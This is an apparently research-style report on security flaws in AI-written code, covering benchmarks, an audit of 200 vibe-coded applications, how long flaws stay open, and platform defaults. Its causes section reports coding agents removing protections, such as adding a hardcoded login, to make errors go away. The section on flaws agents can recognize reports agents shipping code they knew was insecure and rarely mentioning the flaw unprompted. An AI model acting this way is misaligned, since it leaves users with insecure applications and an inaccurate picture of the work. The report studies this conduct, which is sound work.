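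Veracode's repeated tests show almost no progress in security. The company gives each model 80 coding tasks in several languages and checks whether the code compiles and whether it is secure. Compiling is a weaker check of function than the other tests use, because code can compile and still do the wrong thing. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported that the models wrote insecure code in 45% of cases. A year later, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter But Not Safer* (2026) put the average security pass rate at 56%, up from 55% in the first report.

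Veracode's average covers more than 100 models, many of them old, so adding 11 new ones cannot change it much. The new models were also not much better than the earlier ones. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) lists a pass rate of 68% for the best of them, GPT-5.5, and between 50% and 53% for six others, so the 11 average at most about 60%. MSP Channel's *Why LLMs are plateauing* reports that the versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering had already scored 70% or more.

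The average also depends heavily on which flaws Veracode chose to test. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026), models passed only 15% of the tests for cross-site scripting, in which text from one visitor runs as code in another visitor's browser. If the four types of flaw tested count equally, the average pass rate for the other three must be about 70%.

Endor Labs and Veracode could both be right. Endor Labs tests agents that can explore a project and run its tests, and it asks them to be careful. Veracode tests models on isolated tasks without asking for security. The LSCBench results fit this explanation, because 2026 models left flaws in about three-quarters of their working solutions without a security reminder, and three of the four did much better with one. Much of the recent progress may appear only when someone asks for secure code, which many people who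 build software by describing what they want will not know to do. Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code needs checking, but Endor Labs still published results that showed improvement.

### Whether AI-written code is less secure than human code

SusVibes and SecureVibeBench cannot show whether AI or human programmers write more secure code, because both benchmarks consist entirely of tasks that a human programmer once did insecurely. The original programmers would therefore score zero on security, so Fable 5.1's 37.4% does not mean it writes safer code than people do. The benchmarks exclude tasks that people did safely, and an AI might have introduced flaws in some of those.

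Two user studies made a fairer comparison by giving an AI assistant to only some of the programmers. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2023) found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure, as *SWE-chat* (2026) recounts. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce et al., 2023) found a much smaller effect. Student programmers wrote a shopping-list program in C, and those with an assistant made serious security errors at a rate at most 10% higher than those without.

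The studies probably disagree partly because they used different tasks. Perry's participants worked on several problems in which security was central, such as encrypting a message, while Sandoval's worked on one ordinary program. Both studies also used pre-ChatGPT models that suggested pieces of code to a person who was still doing the programming, so the results may not apply to an agent that writes the entire application.

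More recently, *SWE-chat* examined real code changes in records of people working with coding agents. It found that vibe-coded commits, which the agent wrote largely by itself, introduced flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written by humans alone and about 3.2 times the rate of commits that people and agents wrote together. The joint commits therefore introduced flaws at only about 1.2 times the human rate. Most of the extra risk came from the vibe-coded commits, which are likely to get the least human review.

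This does not prove that more human involvement would have prevented the flaws. People who leave everything to an agent may be less skilled programmers, or may be starting new web applications while others make small corrections to mature software. *SWE-chat* also relied on Semgrep, a scanner that searches code for suspicious patterns. When Chen and colleagues checked 120 Semgrep warnings by hand, they judged 11% to be real vulnerabilities, 39% to be risky under certain conditions and 50% to be false alarms. False alarms could distort the comparison if they are more common in some of the three groups than in others, which is possible because AI-written code differs in style from human code.

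*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that AI-written functions had about half as many lines as human-written ones. If AI and human code had the same number of flaws per line, counting flaws per function would make the AI code look about twice as safe. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) also found that AI-generated code was simpler, but it had more high-severity vulnerabilities.

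Other studies of real projects are more favorable to AI. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that when someone fixed a bug in a file, the previous change to that file was AI-written less often than chance would predict. It also found that developers reversed Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. These results are good evidence about ordinary bugs, which users notice and report, but much weaker evidence about security, because a missing access check can go unnoticed for years.

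*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied agents' pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that drew no discussion, and found that 98.5% of them did not change the number of vulnerabilities in the project. This does not contradict the benchmarks, because most software changes have little to do with security. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a study of 7,703 public files labeled as AI-written, which found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python. This share is far below the failure rates on tasks that researchers chose because they are dangerous.

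Agents can differ more from one another than from people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found apparent passwords or keys written into the code in 2.2% of human pull requests, 3.3% of Claude Code's and 0.5% of those from Codex and Cursor. GitGuardian had also found more leaked secrets in commits made with Claude Code than in public commits generally. The lower figures for Codex and Cursor suggest that the Claude Code results should not be generalized to all AI-written code.

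All of these comparisons depend on knowing which code an AI wrote. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out that developers often mix AI and human code without labeling either. A "human" group that contains unlabeled AI code will look more like the AI group, which hides any real difference. Even with perfect labels, comparing vulnerability rates requires knowing how much code each group wrote. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) attributed more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample to humans, but that would reflect poorly on humans only if they wrote much less than 75% of the code.

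The same problem limits attempts to count known vulnerabilities introduced by AI. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts from the fix for a published vulnerability, traces the faulty lines to the commit that introduced them, and checks whether the commit names an AI tool. It then uses a language model to assess whether that commit caused the vulnerability. By March 24, 2026, the project had found 78 such vulnerabilities among 46,831 security advisories, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

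The 0.2% figure probably understates the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes. The researchers could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories, and Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* says that the method cannot detect AI tools that leave no label. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, gave the example of OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be heavily vibe-coded. His team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them. He estimated that the true total across all projects was five to ten times what the team had detected.

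The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. AI-written code may have been getting more dangerous, but there was also more of it, and researchers were examining a few famous projects unusually closely. OpenClaw alone accounted for about a quarter of the cases Zhao's team had confirmed when he spoke to The Register.

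## Why coding agents leave security out

To learn how AI tools introduce security flaws, Deng and colleagues audited vibe-coded applications that were already online and read the history behind every flaw they confirmed. They then gave an agent some of the same tasks again under different conditions.

### The audit of 200 applications

The researchers found their 9,041 applications by searching GitHub for the files and labels that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project. The median project had 8,254 lines of code and about eight days between its first and last commits, or roughly a thousand lines a day, which is more than most people could review carefully.

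The researchers randomly selected 200 of the live web applications. Two AI agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, each audited every application twice, using different security instructions each time. In the first version of the study, these audits produced 9,353 reports, many of them about the same flaw. A language model merged the duplicates and removed reports that nobody could act on. Two of the researchers then checked the remaining reports, including on the live websites, and counted a flaw only if both judged it exploitable.

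Two security researchers who had not helped design the audit reviewed 20 of the applications, without seeing its results, to check whether it had missed anything. They found nothing new, but with only 20 applications the true miss rate could still be as high as 15%.

The audit confirmed 1,186 flaws, about six per application, and 182 of the 200 applications (91%) had at least one. The researchers rated 65.77% of the flaws high or critical. (The first version of the study, which defined vibe coding slightly more loosely, reported 1,471 flaws.) These were the most common types:

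| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Share of flaws | Share of applications affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken access control | People can see or do things they have no permission for | 28.6% | 64.0% |
| Injection | A user's input runs as a command or as code | 16.8% | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | The login check is missing or does not work | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | Passwords, keys or other secrets have weak protection or none | 9.4% | 36.5% |
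| Security misconfiguration | A setting leaves the application open | 9.1% | 36.5% |

About three-quarters of the access-control flaws were in server code, so putting a server between the browser and the database does not help if the agent omits the access check there too.

By contrast, SecurityWeek reported that Xint's study of vibe-coded software found hardly any injection flaws and fewer access-control flaws than expected. Xint credited improvements at the AI labs. Those improvements could explain part of the difference, since the 200 applications presumably include many built with older models.

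The sample consists of open-source projects, so it leaves out the private code behind most business applications. An application counted as "live" if its website responded, so some may have no real users. The AI auditors probably made the count of flaws too low, because Claude Code was checking applications it had often written and may miss the same problems in both roles. Human checking removes false alarms but cannot add flaws that no auditor reported.

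The study also has no comparison group of human-written applications, so it cannot show how many flaws human programmers would have left in the same 200 projects. It cites figures from OWASP, a nonprofit that tracks common web flaws, which put broken access control at 3.74% of applications. The study's own rate is 17 times as high, but Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly because the datasets differ in scope and in how people looked for flaws. Four AI audits of one application will find far more than a routine scan. The study is still good evidence that vibe-coded applications have serious flaws.

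### Three groups of causes

For each flaw, two researchers independently read the faulty code, the commits that produced it and any nearby comments, and recorded how the flaw arose. They merged their descriptions into eight causes and grouped these into memory, objective and knowledge defects.

| Group | How the flaw arose | Flaws | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | The agent protected one part of the application but not other parts that needed the same protection | 110 | 9.3% |
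| Memory | Unfinished or temporary code stayed in the released application | 50 | 4.2% |
| Objective | The agent designed the feature for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% |
| Objective | The agent weakened a protection to make an error go away | 100 | 8.4% |
| Knowledge | The code broke a security rule that nobody had stated | 658 | 55.5% |
| Knowledge | The application relied on a security step that the user did not take | 72 | 6.1% |
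| Knowledge | The code relied on something the agent had made up | 13 | 1.1% |
| Knowledge | The instructions asked for something insecure | 9 | 0.8% |

Memory defects, in which the agent loses track of a security task, account for 13.5% of the flaws. In one application, the login code had a comment that password checking would be added once the database had a place to store passwords. Nobody added it, so the live application logged people in without checking their passwords. Such leftovers are rare, but the researchers rated 90% of them high or critical in severity.

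Objective defects, in which the agent prioritizes making a feature work over making it secure, make up another 23.1%. In one project, the agent got around a Supabase login error by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. The error went away, so the person building the application had no reason to look further.

The remaining 63.4% are knowledge defects, in which neither the user nor the agent states or recognizes a security requirement. One application displayed text from an outside service without sanitizing it, so any code hidden in that text could run in a visitor's browser. Nobody had asked for the text to be sanitized, and the page looked fine without it.

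The shares are uncertain because the researchers usually could not see what the user had typed and had to infer each cause from what was left in the project. They found only nine insecure instructions, including one to "protect" an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which just shifts letters along the alphabet. The true number is probably higher, because the study counted only instructions saved in the project. Some of the 658 flaws in the largest category may also have started with a request that was not kept.

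That category is also so broad that almost any missing protection fits it unless the project's history points to another cause. The name "knowledge defects" suggests that the agent did not know the rule, but the agent may have known it and not applied it.

Other work links unstated requirements to insecure code. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) tested eight models and found vulnerabilities in 66% of cases when the requirements were ambiguous, compared with 52% when security openly conflicted with the requested feature. A visible conflict may make the model more likely to address security.

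### What people leave out of their requests

Experienced programmers leave security out of their requests too. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software developers about security and then watched 14 of them do a coding task with Google's Gemini. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, even though some had just described the relevant risks in the interview. (One passage in the study puts this at 12 of the 14.)

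Only two developers caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned, and years of experience did not predict who would. One noticed that the AI's code for editing a profile accepted any user ID in the request, so anyone could have edited anyone else's profile. After the AI had finished, the other asked it whether any security concerns remained and learned about a risk he had not considered.

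This was a small study with nothing at stake, and one developer said he would not have accepted the same code at work. But the interview had just reminded the participants about security, which should have made them more careful than usual.

In *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*, Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 20 videos of people vibe coding or giving their opinions of it. Of the seven people filmed working, five accepted every change the AI proposed, and three never read the code. One of those three worked for nearly five hours without opening a file, and 43 of his 79 prompts contained a pasted error message.

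Pasting in errors without reading the code could easily lead to flaws like the second login. The agent learns that something is blocked and that the user wants it to work, but not whether the block was there for a reason. The user also has no way to notice if the agent removes a protection.

One video maker announced, "let's go ahead and accept all without even reading." People who make videos may exaggerate for their audience, so their behavior is weak evidence of how often people work this way. Ten of the 20 videos mentioned security risks, including one by someone who never looked at the code.

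### The same tasks under different conditions

Deng and colleagues also tested what affects how likely an agent is to repeat a flaw. They chose 70 of the flaws they could recreate, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. The baseline configuration gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, a short request like one a non-expert might write. Seven other configurations each changed one thing from the baseline. They ran every task three times in each of the eight configurations, for 1,680 runs, and judged by hand whether the flaw had come back.

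| Configuration | What changed | Runs in which the flaw returned (of 210) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Nothing | 54 | 25.7% |
| Hardened setup | The agent also had a ready-made set of security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| "Ready for production" | The request said the code should be ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| "Well-structured code" | The request asked for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
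| Self-check | The request told the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Detailed prompt | The request gave detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |
| Weaker model | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 26.2% |

The phrase "ready for production" cut the rate by more than half, even though it does not mention security or identify the missing protection. For flaws caused by unstated rules, the rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. The agent must therefore have been able to apply many of these rules already, but without the phrase it had no sign that the application was more than an experiment.

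The detailed prompt, by contrast, made every type of flaw more common. The researchers concluded from the agent's work logs that it followed detailed instructions more literally and used less of its own judgment. The detailed description of the original feature may instead have steered the agent toward the original design, including its weakness. Either way, someone who copies technical instructions they do not understand may end up with less secure code than someone who asks in plain words. The developers in the study by Bappy and colleagues found detailed prompts helpful, but they could judge the details, and some included security in them.

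The strongest model did no better than the middle one, but they differed by only one run out of 210, which doesn't show that the stronger model was worse. The models also came from one company and one generation, and the newest Claude models did improve on Endor Labs' security benchmark.

The self-check made little difference, although the first version of the study, which had fewer runs, ranked it among the most effective prompts. Small differences in the table could easily be due to chance, because the 210 runs in each row cover only 70 tasks, each run three times. All three runs gave the same result in 78% of cases, so the 210 runs provide less information than 210 separate tasks would. In the other 22%, the same agent given the same request produced the flaw on some attempts but not others.

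Results for individual causes are weaker still. "Ready for production" appeared to triple the rate of flaws that came from insecure instructions, from 8.3% to 25%, but that is a change from one run in 12 to three. Task selection matters less to the overall result. Knowledge defects were 63% of the audited flaws but only 43% of the replayed tasks. Weighting the groups by their share of the audited flaws would lower the baseline only to about 24%.

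The replay also checked each run only for the original flaw or a similar one. An agent that avoided that flaw may have introduced a different one, so 11% is not an estimate of the share of applications that would be insecure when people ask for production-ready code.

### What a security instruction changes

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) describes a larger experiment with a more explicit request. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each built 100 web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, such as strong password storage and a check that users can reach only their own records. Security scanners then examined all 400 applications.

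The extra paragraph reduced the average number of warnings per application from about 20 to about 13.5, and it worked about equally well with both agents. Serious warnings about the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Most of the overall improvement was in basic settings, such as those that control cookies and how browsers handle a page. Nobody had confirmed the scanners' warnings, but the same scanners checked both versions, so the difference between the versions is more informative than the totals.

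The paragraph also led the applications to use about twice as many packages (ready-made code from other programmers), and serious warnings about known flaws in those packages rose from 198 to 344. Some agents treated the requirements as a list of features to build. Among comparable JavaScript applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 95% included a login or session package with the paragraph, up from 45% without it.

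The agents added more packages, but not worse ones on average, since the number of serious warnings per package did not rise. Each package needs updates that a person who never reads the code is unlikely to install. Much of the increase came from three packages. Andročec compared 67 applications that used at least one package of this kind with 12 that used only alternatives doing the same jobs. All 67 had serious package warnings and none of the 12 did. He suggests naming safer packages in the prompt. This seems sensible, although he made the comparison only after seeing the results, and 12 applications is a small group.

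Other experiments found much less benefit from security prompts. In *Broken by Default* (2026), telling five older models to follow good security practice reduced the average vulnerability rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and memory-handling mistakes hardly changed. A survey by Iha et al. (2026), *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, cites research in which security prompts changed the types of flaws but did not reliably make flaws less common.

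These results are consistent if a general instruction helps mainly where the right protection is standard. An agent building a new application has to decide how to store passwords and configure cookies, and a reminder can easily improve those choices. A reminder helps less when the agent has to work out what this particular code should refuse. Likewise, in the LSCBench tests, a reminder was almost useless when the task required deciding which data to withhold.

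Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026), in *PRECEPT*, measured how specific the advice has to be. They gave three coding agents small Python tasks, each with one likely flaw, and counted the runs in which the code worked but contained that flaw:

| Advice given to the agent | Runs with working but insecure code |
| --- | --- |
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 of OWASP's secure coding principles | 24.2% |
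| Only the principles relevant to the flaw | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for that kind of code | 16.7% |
| What this task's code must check | 6.9% |

The differences among the first four rows are too small to rule out chance. An agent given general principles has to work out where they apply, and it seems to miss that step. The most specific advice works best, but only someone who already knows about the flaw can write it. All three agents ran on the same model, Qwen3.6, so other models might need less help.

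### Flaws that agents can recognize

In the replay by Deng and colleagues, the flaw returned in 434 runs. In 90 of these (20.7%), the agent explicitly noted the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway. It often wrote a warning or a comment instead of the protection. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes the same behavior, including code with a comment that it was "HIGHLY insecure in a real application". Users who never open the file won't see such a comment.

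Agents recognize many more of their flaws when asked. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, asked three agents to check their own newly written insecure code for bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw 69.9% of the time on average. Agents rarely mentioned the flaw without being asked; Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of its final messages, while GPT-6 Astra and two other models never did.

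This seems to conflict with the replay, where a self-check hardly helped. The self-check in the replay was part of the original request, while Sun and colleagues asked a separate question after the agent had finished. A separate review may work better because the agent is no longer trying to complete the feature, but neither study compared the two directly.

Sun and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents copy flaws from nearby code. They removed a piece of code from real projects written in C and C++ and asked agents to write it again. Each project had two versions, and the task was identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safety check in one version and lacked it in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that resisted the known attack 91% of the time when the nearby code was secure and 42% of the time when it was not. The average gap across five models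 was 35.4 percentage points.

The gap was much smaller, about eight points, when agents built a new web application next to unrelated ones, presumably because they had less need to read the existing code. Telling agents to follow the project's style made the problem worse. A general security reminder helped, but GPT-5.6 Sol still fell from 100% with secure code nearby to 68% with insecure code.

The agents often explained that they had followed the existing code. Such explanations are weak evidence on their own, as with the Replit agent's claim that it had "panicked", but here the experiment supports them. Copying can also make security debt grow, because an agent that leaves out a check early in a project may repeat the omission in later features if nobody notices it.

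Fixing a flaw once does not stop an agent from repeating it in later work. When Guo and colleagues showed their agents a failed security test, the agents repaired the code 85.7% of the time. But in a new session, they made the same type of mistake in 26.7% of runs, almost exactly as often as agents that had never seen the failure. None of them saved a note about the repair unless asked. Nearly half of the notes they did write described the particular functions or fields they had fixed, so the notes helped with variations of the same task but not clearly with other tasks.

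The researchers got better results by keeping a list of security principles for each agent and revising it after failures. They accepted a revision only if it made the code more secure in new runs without breaking much that worked. This reduced repeated mistakes to 11.5%. But the method needs practice tasks with security tests, which someone who builds software by describing it is unlikely to have.

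## How long flaws stay open after release

Better models and more specific instructions can reduce the number of flaws in new applications, but they don't fix flaws in applications already online. Those flaws stay open until someone repairs them or takes the application down. Security debt therefore depends on how fast developers add flaws and how fast owners fix them.

### The arithmetic of security debt

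Suppose that developers add n flaws each month and owners fix a share f of the flaws that are open. A stock of S flaws then grows by n and shrinks by f × S every month. It stops changing when the two amounts are equal, which gives:

S = n/f

In an invented example, developers add 1,000 flaws a month (n = 1,000) and owners fix 10% of open flaws each month (f = 0.10). The number of open flaws settles at 10,000. Owners then fix 1,000 flaws a month, as many as developers add, and the average flaw stays open for 1/f months, or ten.

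Halving n or doubling f would bring the stock down to 5,000 in the long run. Doubling f gets there sooner, because the gap between the stock and its new level shrinks by a share f each month:

| Change to the example | Flaws open after a year | Flaws open in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Half as many new flaws | about 6,400 | 5,000 |
| Twice the share fixed each month | about 5,300 | 5,000 |
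| No new flaws at all | about 2,800 | 0 |

Even if AI tools stopped introducing new flaws, more than a quarter of the existing ones would still be open a year later.

### How quickly organizations fix their software

The invented 10% is close to the median organization's repair rate in Veracode's 2026 report, which is around 10% of flaws a month. The report covers 1.6 million applications from companies, software suppliers and open-source projects. But its chart of individual applications appears to show a median of only 4.4%, with the slowest tenth fixing practically nothing. At 4.4%, 1,000 new flaws a month would eventually build up to almost 23,000 open flaws.

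Veracode also estimates that half of all flaws are still open after 243 days. If owners kept fixing the same share every month, that half-life would imply the figures in the middle column below. The actual figures are higher, especially for old flaws:

| Time since discovery | Still open at a constant repair rate | Still open in Veracode's data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 35% | 42% |
| Two years | 12% | 28% |
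| Five years | Under 1% | 10% |

Owners fix more than half of their flaws in the first year but only a third of the remaining ones in the second. Presumably they fix the easy ones first, or forget the ones they put off. The simple formula therefore underestimates how long flaws will stay open when many of them are already old.

Flaws in packages take even longer to fix. Half are still open after 358 days, partly because updating one package can break another that relies on it. This delay matters for AI-built applications because agents readily add packages.

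Between Veracode's 2025 and 2026 reports, the share of organizations with flaws open for more than a year rose from 74% to 82%, and the share of applications with such flaws rose from 42% to 49%. Repair became slightly faster, so the most likely explanation is that developers added flaws faster than before. Some of the increase may come from wider testing, since Veracode counts only flaws that tests find. The company did not measure how much AI-written code contributed.

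Repair statistics can also count flaws as fixed when nobody fixed them. Veracode noticed applications in which thousands of flaws seemed to have been fixed at once. Often a developer had scanned the wrong files and then the right ones, and the software recorded every flaw missing from the second scan as fixed. The largest 0.01% of these events accounted for more than a tenth of all apparent repairs, so Veracode excluded such events.

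Most people who build an application by describing it to an AI have no list of its flaws, unlike the organizations in this data, so their repair rate is probably lower.

### Whether owners act on a warning

In March 2024, researchers who had scanned websites that used Firebase reported finding more than 124 million unprotected records across about 900 sites, including 20 million passwords, many stored as plain text. Willison (2024), in *900 Sites, 125 million accounts, 1 vulnerability*, thought it most worrying that only 24% of the site owners the researchers contacted fixed the fault.

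The researchers sent 842 emails, and 200 owners fixed the fault, according to Cyber Security News. Only 715 of the emails arrived, so about 28% of the owners who could have read one made the repair. Eight owners replied, so nearly all of those who fixed the fault did so without telling the researchers. The group had started with one company, the hiring service Chattr, which fixed its database one day after their report, SecurityWeek reported.

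One of the same researchers later tested Android apps and got a much worse result. In *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances*, MrBruh tested the databases behind 800,000 popular apps around the end of 2025 and found 11,126 that exposed user records. Warnings reached developers' inboxes in 8,270 cases, and 220 led to a click on the link inside. A month later, owners had closed 228 databases, about 2.8% of the number of warnings delivered.

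Those 228 databases held 92 million records, roughly three times as many per database as the average for all exposed databases. Larger apps may be more likely to have someone who reads the mail, although a few very large ones could account for the difference. One scan covered websites and the other phone apps, and a month is a short time to wait for a repair, so the fall from 24% to 2.8% does not show that owners have become more careless.

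*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about ten million websites and found 1,748 working access keys for 14 services, including Amazon's cloud and OpenAI. Older copies of the pages showed that the keys had been public for 12 months on average. When owners weren't warned, only about 10% of the keys disappeared in the first month.

After the researchers emailed the owners, half of the exposed keys disappeared from the pages within two weeks, but owners revoked only 26% of the working keys, so the rest still worked for anyone who had copied them. By day 172, the share revoked had reached 44%, but the number of keys visible on the pages had risen again, from 706 to 1,019. The researchers think this was probably accidental. Most of the keys they found in browser code were in files that a publishing tool had assembled. An owner who deletes a key from the published file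 but not from the tool's settings could easily put it back with the next update.

Some owners fix security problems without being warned. For *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, Vallet and Monnier (2026) scanned 129 shipping companies, ports and related organizations in March 2026, sent reports to some of them, and scanned most of them again in November. Of the serious problems they could recheck, 52% were gone at organizations that had been sent a report and 54% at those that had not. The groups were small, with 44 and 35 problems, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the reports.

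The drop in exposed keys was too fast to be ordinary maintenance, so warnings seem to work in some settings. But the 24% in the Firebase scan includes an unknown number of owners who would have fixed the fault anyway. New flaws also offset some of the progress. The maritime scans found 18 new serious problems in the same eight months in which 42 old ones disappeared.

None of these studies was limited to AI-built software. The large scans of Lovable and Supabase sites measured how much was exposed, but no published rescan appears to measure how many of those applications their owners later secured. The Firebase results are the closest substitute because they involve the same fault. They suggest that most owners of exposed databases do nothing in the first weeks after an email warning, but they can't be used to calculate a repair rate for Lovable.

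### Why small applications stay open

Many small applications probably have nobody maintaining them. Work on the projects that Deng and colleagues collected typically lasted about eight days. Some of those projects were new and may have received more work later, but others must have been finished or abandoned while their websites stayed online.

The formula also fails for abandoned applications, because their repair rate is zero. If 300 of the 1,000 new flaws each month are in applications that nobody maintains, the other 700 still lead to a stable stock of 7,000. But the flaws in the abandoned applications reach 7,200 after two years and keep accumulating until someone takes the applications offline.

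An owner who wants to fix a flaw may not be able to tell whether a repair worked. Linkable's database, for example, still had a security hole two months after Palmer first found one. An owner who cannot read the database rules to check what they allow has to trust the agent that wrote them or test the application as a stranger would, which is not an obvious step.

Researchers also have trouble finding someone to report flaws to. Demir and colleagues sent 9,746 emails to some of the most visited sites on the web, using published security contacts and standard addresses such as "security@" and "info@", and 58% bounced. A personal project on an app builder's domain often has no email address of its own.

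Hosting companies could reach every owner, but they are reluctant to step in. Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 web-hosting providers for *Behind the Curtain* and found that repairs often stall because the providers regard application faults as the customer's problem. Google took a similar position when MrBruh sent it the list of exposed Firebase databases. It said it could not know which owners had opened their data on purpose, and that closing the databases itself might break working apps.

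MrBruh found that Google's Firebase website automatically warned owners when their rules let in everyone, but not when the rules let in anyone with an account, the setting that had exposed Chat & Ask AI. Google said it emailed owners weekly about both settings and was considering a website warning for the second. It closed MrBruh's report as intended behavior.

When a platform changes its software, older projects may not benefit. For example, Abbi Labs notes that Supabase's stricter default of October 30, 2026, covers only new tables. A change like this reduces n but doesn't affect f. In the invented example, removing even 70% of the excess would take most of a year.

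### AI tools that find and repair flaws

An AI tool reduces security debt only if someone finds the flaw, writes a fix that works and publishes it to the live application.

AI tools are already good at finding flaws, as seen in their results on OpenClaw and on the 200 applications that Deng and colleagues audited. They are just as useful to attackers. Veracode warns that attackers could use AI to find old, unfixed flaws, which would make an unrepaired application more dangerous even if its code stayed the same.

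Finding flaws also creates work for the people who sort the reports. The agents in that audit produced about 47 reports per application, many of them duplicates, and people still had to check the ones left after a language model filtered them.

OpenClaw's maintainers rejected nearly seven invalid reports a day in early 2026, which shows how much time a popular project can lose to reports that lead to no repair. Their count does not separate reports written with AI from the others, so it is not a false-alarm rate for AI tools.

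Writing the fix is harder. *SIExBench* (2026) tested how well agents could repair Python and Java code that exposed sensitive information. It combined six agent programs with three models, for 18 combinations:

| What the code exposed | Average repair rate | Tasks that at least one combination solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passwords, keys and other credentials | 32.8% | 64.3% |
| Private records | 27.9% | 55.6% |
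| Business records | 34.1% | 68.2% |
| Contents of files | 21.4% | 38.5% |

The last row covers only 13 tasks. No single combination repaired more than a third of the private-record exposures, but together the combinations repaired over half. Running several agents would therefore produce more correct fixes, but someone would still have to identify which fixes were correct.

These results are much worse than those of Guo and colleagues, whose agents repaired most of their flawed code after seeing a failed security test. Those agents had small tasks and could see from the failed test that something specific was wrong, whereas the owner of an exposed database usually has no such test.

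A project's maintainer might reject a repair that passes a benchmark, perhaps because it breaks another feature or is hard to maintain. Benchmark scores are therefore a weak guide to how many AI-written fixes real projects accept. Veracode, which sells an AI repair tool, recommends using such tools with human review for simple, repetitive flaws. It suggests that organizations with a large backlog aim to raise their monthly repair rate from below 5% to above 10% within two quarters. By the formula, that increase would at least halve their stock of open flaws in the long run, but it is a target, not a measured result.

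Small applications fall behind when their owners don't publish available fixes. Suppose these applications contain 1,000 flaws, and an AI tool finds 900 of them and writes correct fixes for a third of those, or 300. If owners publish only a quarter of the fixes, they close 75 flaws. The share could be higher, because owners might accept a finished repair more readily than a warning email. But if an application is abandoned, no one publishes the fix and the flaw stays open.

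Deng and colleagues found that larger applications had more flaws in total, but smaller ones had more flaws relative to the amount of code they contained.

Any volunteer can contribute a fix to an open-source project, as long as a maintainer accepts it. With an application on an app builder, outsiders usually cannot see the code or change the database rules, so a fix has to come from the owner or the platform. A platform could scan everything it hosts, but, as Google has objected, some data is public on purpose. A mistaken repair might hide a restaurant's menu or stop a shop from taking orders. The risk is smaller for an application that nobody has visited in months, so the platform could take its database offline and restore it if the owner asks.

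## Safer defaults and checks before publication

Most owners of an exposed database do nothing in the first weeks after an email warning, so it helps to prevent the exposure. Hosting companies and app builders can reduce the risk by choosing safer default settings and by checking an application before its owner publishes it.

### Settings that nobody revisits

Default settings matter most for the projects that get the least attention. Suppose databases start out open and their owners have to close them. If careful programmers do this in 95 of 100 projects, and people who build by describing what they want to an AI do it in only 20 of 100, the first group leaves five databases open and the second leaves 80. If databases started out closed, those 80 would stay closed even though nobody had thought about them.

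An open default also hides mistakes, because the application still works when a table is open by accident and nobody has a reason to recheck the setting. If a table is closed by accident, a screen comes up empty or shows an error, which prompts the owner or the agent to check the setting.

Defaults affect finished applications in the same way. KIberblick's *Grok Build* (2026) reports that 94.7% of 37,571 published applications made with Grok opened without a login. When the security firm Claroc published an application from a paid account, "Anyone with the link" was already selected. Most of the open applications were games, calculators and similar things whose makers probably wanted visitors, so the 94.7% doesn't show how many people the default misled. The roughly one in ten that held internal or personal data are a better indication of how many were misled.

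### Supabase's new default for tables

Supabase automatically creates an interface, the Data API, that lets browser code read and change a project's tables. Before 2026, the Data API could reach every new table in the "public" schema, the standard group of tables, many of which hold private data despite the name. Signed-out visitors and signed-in users both had permission to read, add, change and delete records in those tables, so row-level security was the only remaining protection.

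Supabase (2026) announced on April 28 that new tables would no longer be accessible until someone explicitly granted access. It explained that when the company started, a person reviewed each database change and turned on row-level security during the review. Now agents, scripts and AI platforms also create tables, often without anyone reading the change.

| Date (2026) | Planned step | Evidence that it took effect |
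| --- | --- | --- |
| April 28 | Owners can choose the new setting when they create a project | Supabase announced it as available that day |
| May 30 | The setting becomes the default for new projects, over a few weeks | Supabase updated its local tools to match in June |
| October 30 | The setting applies to new tables in existing projects | Sources conflict |

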